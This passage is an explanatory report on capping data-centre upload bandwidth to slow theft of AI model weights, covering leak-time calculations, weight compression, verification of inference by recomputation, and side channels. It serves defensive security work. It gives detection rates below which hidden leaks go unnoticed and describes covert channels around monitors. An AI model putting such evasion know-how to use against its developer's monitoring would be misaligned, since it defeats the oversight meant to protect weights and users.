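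At this stage, Anthropic was defending mainly against criminals and other non-state groups. Its scope excluded states that target the company specifically and insiders with regular access to the weights. The controls rely partly on detection, since Anthropic says its security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft.

The SL5 draft standard of March 2026 goes further by requiring a cap that works even if nobody detects the theft. Thiergart and colleagues require hardware to enforce the cap on each weight enclave. They add monitoring and a running account of the data sent, with the hardware cap as the last defence if those fail. Each company must set the cap low enough that stealing its model would take unacceptably long.

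### Calculating the leak time

The time needed to leak a complete set of weights is

*T* = *S* / (*k* × *f* × *B*)

- *S* is the size of the weights in bits.
- *k* is the compression factor, so *k* = 10 means that the thief can shrink the weights to a tenth of their size.
- *f* is the share of outgoing traffic that can carry hidden data.
- *B* is the outbound rate in bits per second.

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. If the thief can use the whole link and does not compress the weights, *k* and *f* are both 1.

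| Outbound rate | Time to leak 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| 5 kilobits per second | 51 years |

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) gives the lowest rate and calculates that a model with 70 billion one-byte weights would take more than three years to leak at that speed.

Real answers need more bandwidth. If a service sends a million tokens (words or parts of words) per second at 16 bits each, *B* is 16 megabits per second.

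| Assumptions | Time to leak 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| All of the traffic can carry stolen data | 5.8 days |
| 1% of the traffic can carry it | 579 days |
| 1% can carry it, and the weights shrink tenfold | 58 days |

These inputs are illustrative and do not describe any company's service.

*B* has to be the total across all exits. If 10,000 servers each had a limit of 1 megabit per second, a thief who controlled them all could send a different piece of the weights from each and finish in about 13 minutes.

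A longer leak also gives the defender more chances to notice. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume a fixed chance *p* of detection each day, so the thief succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*, where *T* is the length of the leak in days. If *p* is 1%, a thief who needs 579 days has about a 0.3% chance of finishing, but one who needs 58 days has a 56% chance. With their figure of 0.1%, the chances rise to 56% and 94%. They acknowledge that the model doesn't account for the possibility that a thief who moves data faster might be easier to catch.

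A slow leak may also finish only after the model is obsolete, so its owner has to compare *T* with how long the model will remain worth stealing.

### How far weights compress

Companies already compress weights, often by a factor of two or four, to run models more cheaply. A thief can compress them further because the stolen copy does not have to work immediately, and the thief can repair it later with extra training.

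Brown and colleagues compressed two small open-weight models that originally used 16 bits per weight, retrained them briefly and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores about 25%.

| Model size | Bits per weight after compression | Reduction in size | Score before | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 1.15 | About 14 times | 56.5 | 54.9 |
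| 1.5 billion weights | 0.58 | About 28 times | 56.5 | 48.4 |
| 7 billion weights | 2.26 | About 7 times | 70.5 | 61.2 |
| 7 billion weights | 1.52 | About 11 times | 70.5 | 48.5 |

Their claim of 16-fold compression with little loss comes from the first row. The larger model lost far more, but it received only 50 million tokens of repair training, compared with a billion for the smaller one, so the experiment cannot show whether larger models are harder to compress.

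Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models are easier to compress. They report that a model with 70 billion weights might shrink 160-fold, but they measured only how close the restored weights were to the originals and did not run full tests of the model's abilities. A model can work poorly even if the average error in its weights is small, so the 160-fold figure is much weaker evidence than the exam scores.

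In the example with 1% of traffic usable, 16-fold compression would shorten the leak from 579 days to 36, and 160-fold compression would shorten it to less than four. No published test covers a leading company's own model. A cautious designer would allow for at least tenfold compression, without counting it twice if *S* already reflects compression.

Brown and colleagues trained one model to make its weights harder to compress, but this raised the cost of compression by only 3% to 10%. A more promising measure was to embed a code in the weights that records where and when a copy was in use. The code survived further training, but the researchers did not test whether someone could deliberately remove it. It could help a company trace a stolen copy but would not prevent the theft.

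### Checking answers by recomputation

A developer can also reduce *f*, the share of traffic that can hide data. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose doing this by rerunning some of the answers:

1. The service logs each question and answer, along with the seed, a number that determines the random choices the model makes while writing.
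2. An isolated computer picks a random sample from the log.
3. It runs a trusted copy of the model with the same questions and seeds.
4. It compares the results with the answers that the service sent.
5. The security team investigates differences that honest errors cannot easily explain.

With the same model and seed, the two computers should choose the same tokens, but they sometimes differ because chips round numbers differently depending on how they group the work. A thief could hide data among these differences. Checking the answer takes less computation than writing it, because the second computer can process the finished text in one pass.

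Rinberg and colleagues tested four models with 500 questions. For one with 30 billion weights, they calculated that a thief could use less than 0.5% of the traffic to carry weights without failing the check, which would make the theft at least 200 times slower. The 0.5% figure is an upper limit on the information that accepted answers could carry, and a real thief would probably manage less. In their example, a one-terabyte model would leak in a day without the check and in more than 200 days with it. They give the traffic as "1000Gb" a day, which matches those times only if it means gigabytes, not gigabits.

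The limit holds only if the thief cannot reach the checking computer or the logs and cannot predict which answers will be checked, and if no hidden path exists outside the answers. The computer checks answers after they are logged, so the defence also needs people who act on an alarm.

Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine small signs of tampering across many answers. The choice is important because false alarms add up. A rule that wrongly flagged one token in 10,000 would produce an average of ten false alarms across 250 honest answers of 400 tokens each.

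Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested a version of the 2025 rule that raised an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. This version raised false alarms on nearly every stream of honest answers and completely missed the simpler of two simulated attacks. The results show a problem with this way of using the rule but do not refute the 2025 limit on how much data could get through.

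Their own method keeps a running score that rises with each answer containing an unusual mismatch and falls with each answer without one. The computer first measures how often honest answers produce such mismatches, then raises an alarm when the score shows a sustained excess above that rate. If conditions stay the same, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. A change in the model, the software or the kind of questions users ask could break that guarantee, so the operator would have to measure the honest rate again.

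The tests covered four models, with 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers per setting. The method never raised a false alarm on honest answers. It caught every attack by a thief who did not know the seeds, typically after 6 to 14 answers. A thief who knew the seeds could do better. The method caught every leak of about 0.026 bits per token for one model, but none at 0.030 bits per token for another.

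If every answer carried stolen data at 0.03 bits per token, the service in the earlier example would take more than eight years to leak one terabyte, or about ten months with tenfold compression. But leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that rates this low may slow the theft of weights enough but do not protect small secrets.

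### Are the weights much larger than the answers?

The SL5 draft makes its cap conditional on the weights being substantially larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. Otherwise, according to Thiergart and colleagues, the company needs other controls, which they do not specify.

Greenblatt tested the condition with a deliberately large example. He imagined a future model whose weights take up 100 terabytes after compression and which writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of eight billion people. If all that text takes up less space than the weights, a thief could not send out all the weights in it, even by using every bit.

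| Bits per token sent | Total size of the books | Compared with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,600 terabytes | 16 times larger |
| 1 | 100 terabytes | The same size |
| 0.1 | 10 terabytes | One-tenth |

How fast weights could leak depends almost entirely on how well the answers compress. Redwood Research suggests keeping copies of a weaker model, whose theft the company could tolerate, inside and outside the protected network. The strong model writes the answer inside. The weaker model predicts each token, and the system sends only the information needed to correct its predictions. The copy outside then rebuilds the answer for the user.

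In a small experiment using small models that always chose their most likely next token, this took less than one bit per token. The results suggested that reaching 0.1 bits would need further measures. At one bit per token, the million-token service would need 1 megabit per second instead of 16, so a thief who took over the whole link would need 93 days to send one terabyte. Users would notice, because the thief would be replacing every real answer.

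Outsiders can't easily establish the real ratio of weights to traffic, because developers hold the necessary figures. Greenblatt cited a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company generated around 100 billion words a day, or about 1.2 million words per second across all its models, so the service in the example was not unrealistically large even then. Some later changes may favour the defender. A reader's comment under the LessWrong copy of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) argues that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 probably do more computing for each token that reaches the user than GPT-4 did at its release, since most of their reasoning never has to be sent out.

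Popular small models are harder to protect. Companies design them to be cheap to run, so they may generate far more tokens than they have weights. A model with 30 billion weights of one byte each would leak through the 16-megabit service in about 17 days if 1% of the traffic could carry stolen weights, and in less than two days with tenfold compression.

Images and speech also use up much more of the limit than text. Brown and colleagues give estimates for a model of 3.6 terabytes, with a thief who receives answers through 200,000 accounts and can use 10% of their traffic. Their inputs produce these times:

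| Average output per account each day | Full-size weights | Weights compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |

One proposal is to separate the servers that hold the language model from those that produce the final images or speech. Only text would then cross the first boundary, so the data limit there could stay low. This works when a separate model makes the images, but not when the protected model produces them itself.

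Demand also varies during the day. If a service averages eight megabits per second but needs 16 at its busiest, a cap set for the busiest hour leaves half the allowed capacity unused on average. Adding a daily allowance would reduce that spare capacity, which is one use for the running account of traffic in the SL5 draft.

An isolated company that uses its best model mainly for its own research, the case the draft was written for, can meet the condition more easily than a public service with millions of users. But automated research could also produce a lot of text, so a company would have to measure how much of it needs to leave the enclave before choosing a cap.

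### What a cap leaves exposed

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* observes that weights are too large for anyone to memorise or pass on in conversation, unlike an algorithm or an idea. The same difference in size limits what a cap can do. At 5 kilobits per second, a thief would need the following times to send uncompressed files of various illustrative sizes:

| Stolen item | Size | Time |
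|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 bits | 0.05 seconds |
| Note describing a new training method | 10 kilobytes | 16 seconds |
| Source code | 10 megabytes | 4.4 hours |
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 51 years |

The SL5 draft lists AI research and software among the assets to protect, so the cap can meet only part of the draft's aim. Anthropic likewise said that its 2025 measures protected weights and that it handled its other intellectual property and customers' data separately. User data needs its own protection because a private conversation is as easy to leak as a research note.

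Distillation, which trains a new model on the original's answers, also gets past a cap, although the cap limits how many answers a competitor can collect. Brown and colleagues note that such copies usually perform much worse than the original. Greenblatt considered a thief who trains a smaller copy inside the data centre and sends that out, but thought this would be hard to hide because the training would occupy many chips for a long time.

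An intruder who controls the servers may not need to copy the weights. They could use the model where it is, without the developer's monitoring, and send out only the results. Greenblatt thought this was probably considerably less harmful than losing the weights but could still cause huge problems. He guessed that a developer could make it hard for an intruder to do this without eventually being detected.

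The cap also applies only to the cable it is fitted to. MIRI surveyed other ways to get signals out of a data centre, including radio, power lines and vibrations in metal or water. Laboratory demonstrations have ranged from about 1 kilobit per second through power lines to 17 megabits per second through a steel plate. After three weeks of research, MIRI concluded that shielding, deliberate noise, sensors and inspections could probably hold total leakage to a few kilobits per second. MIRI was studying a different problem, in which inspectors check a data centre whose owner they do not trust. Its estimate that the equipment would cost less than 1% as much as the computers is untested.

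Carrying a storage device out of the building can move data much faster than any of these. One terabyte drive carried out in a day averages 93 megabits per second, more than 18,000 times the cap of 5 kilobits per second. Greenblatt proposed a data centre with thick walls and a single entrance, where guards would search and scan everyone who left and staff would work in groups that watched each other. He noted that scanners might still miss a storage device with no metal in it.
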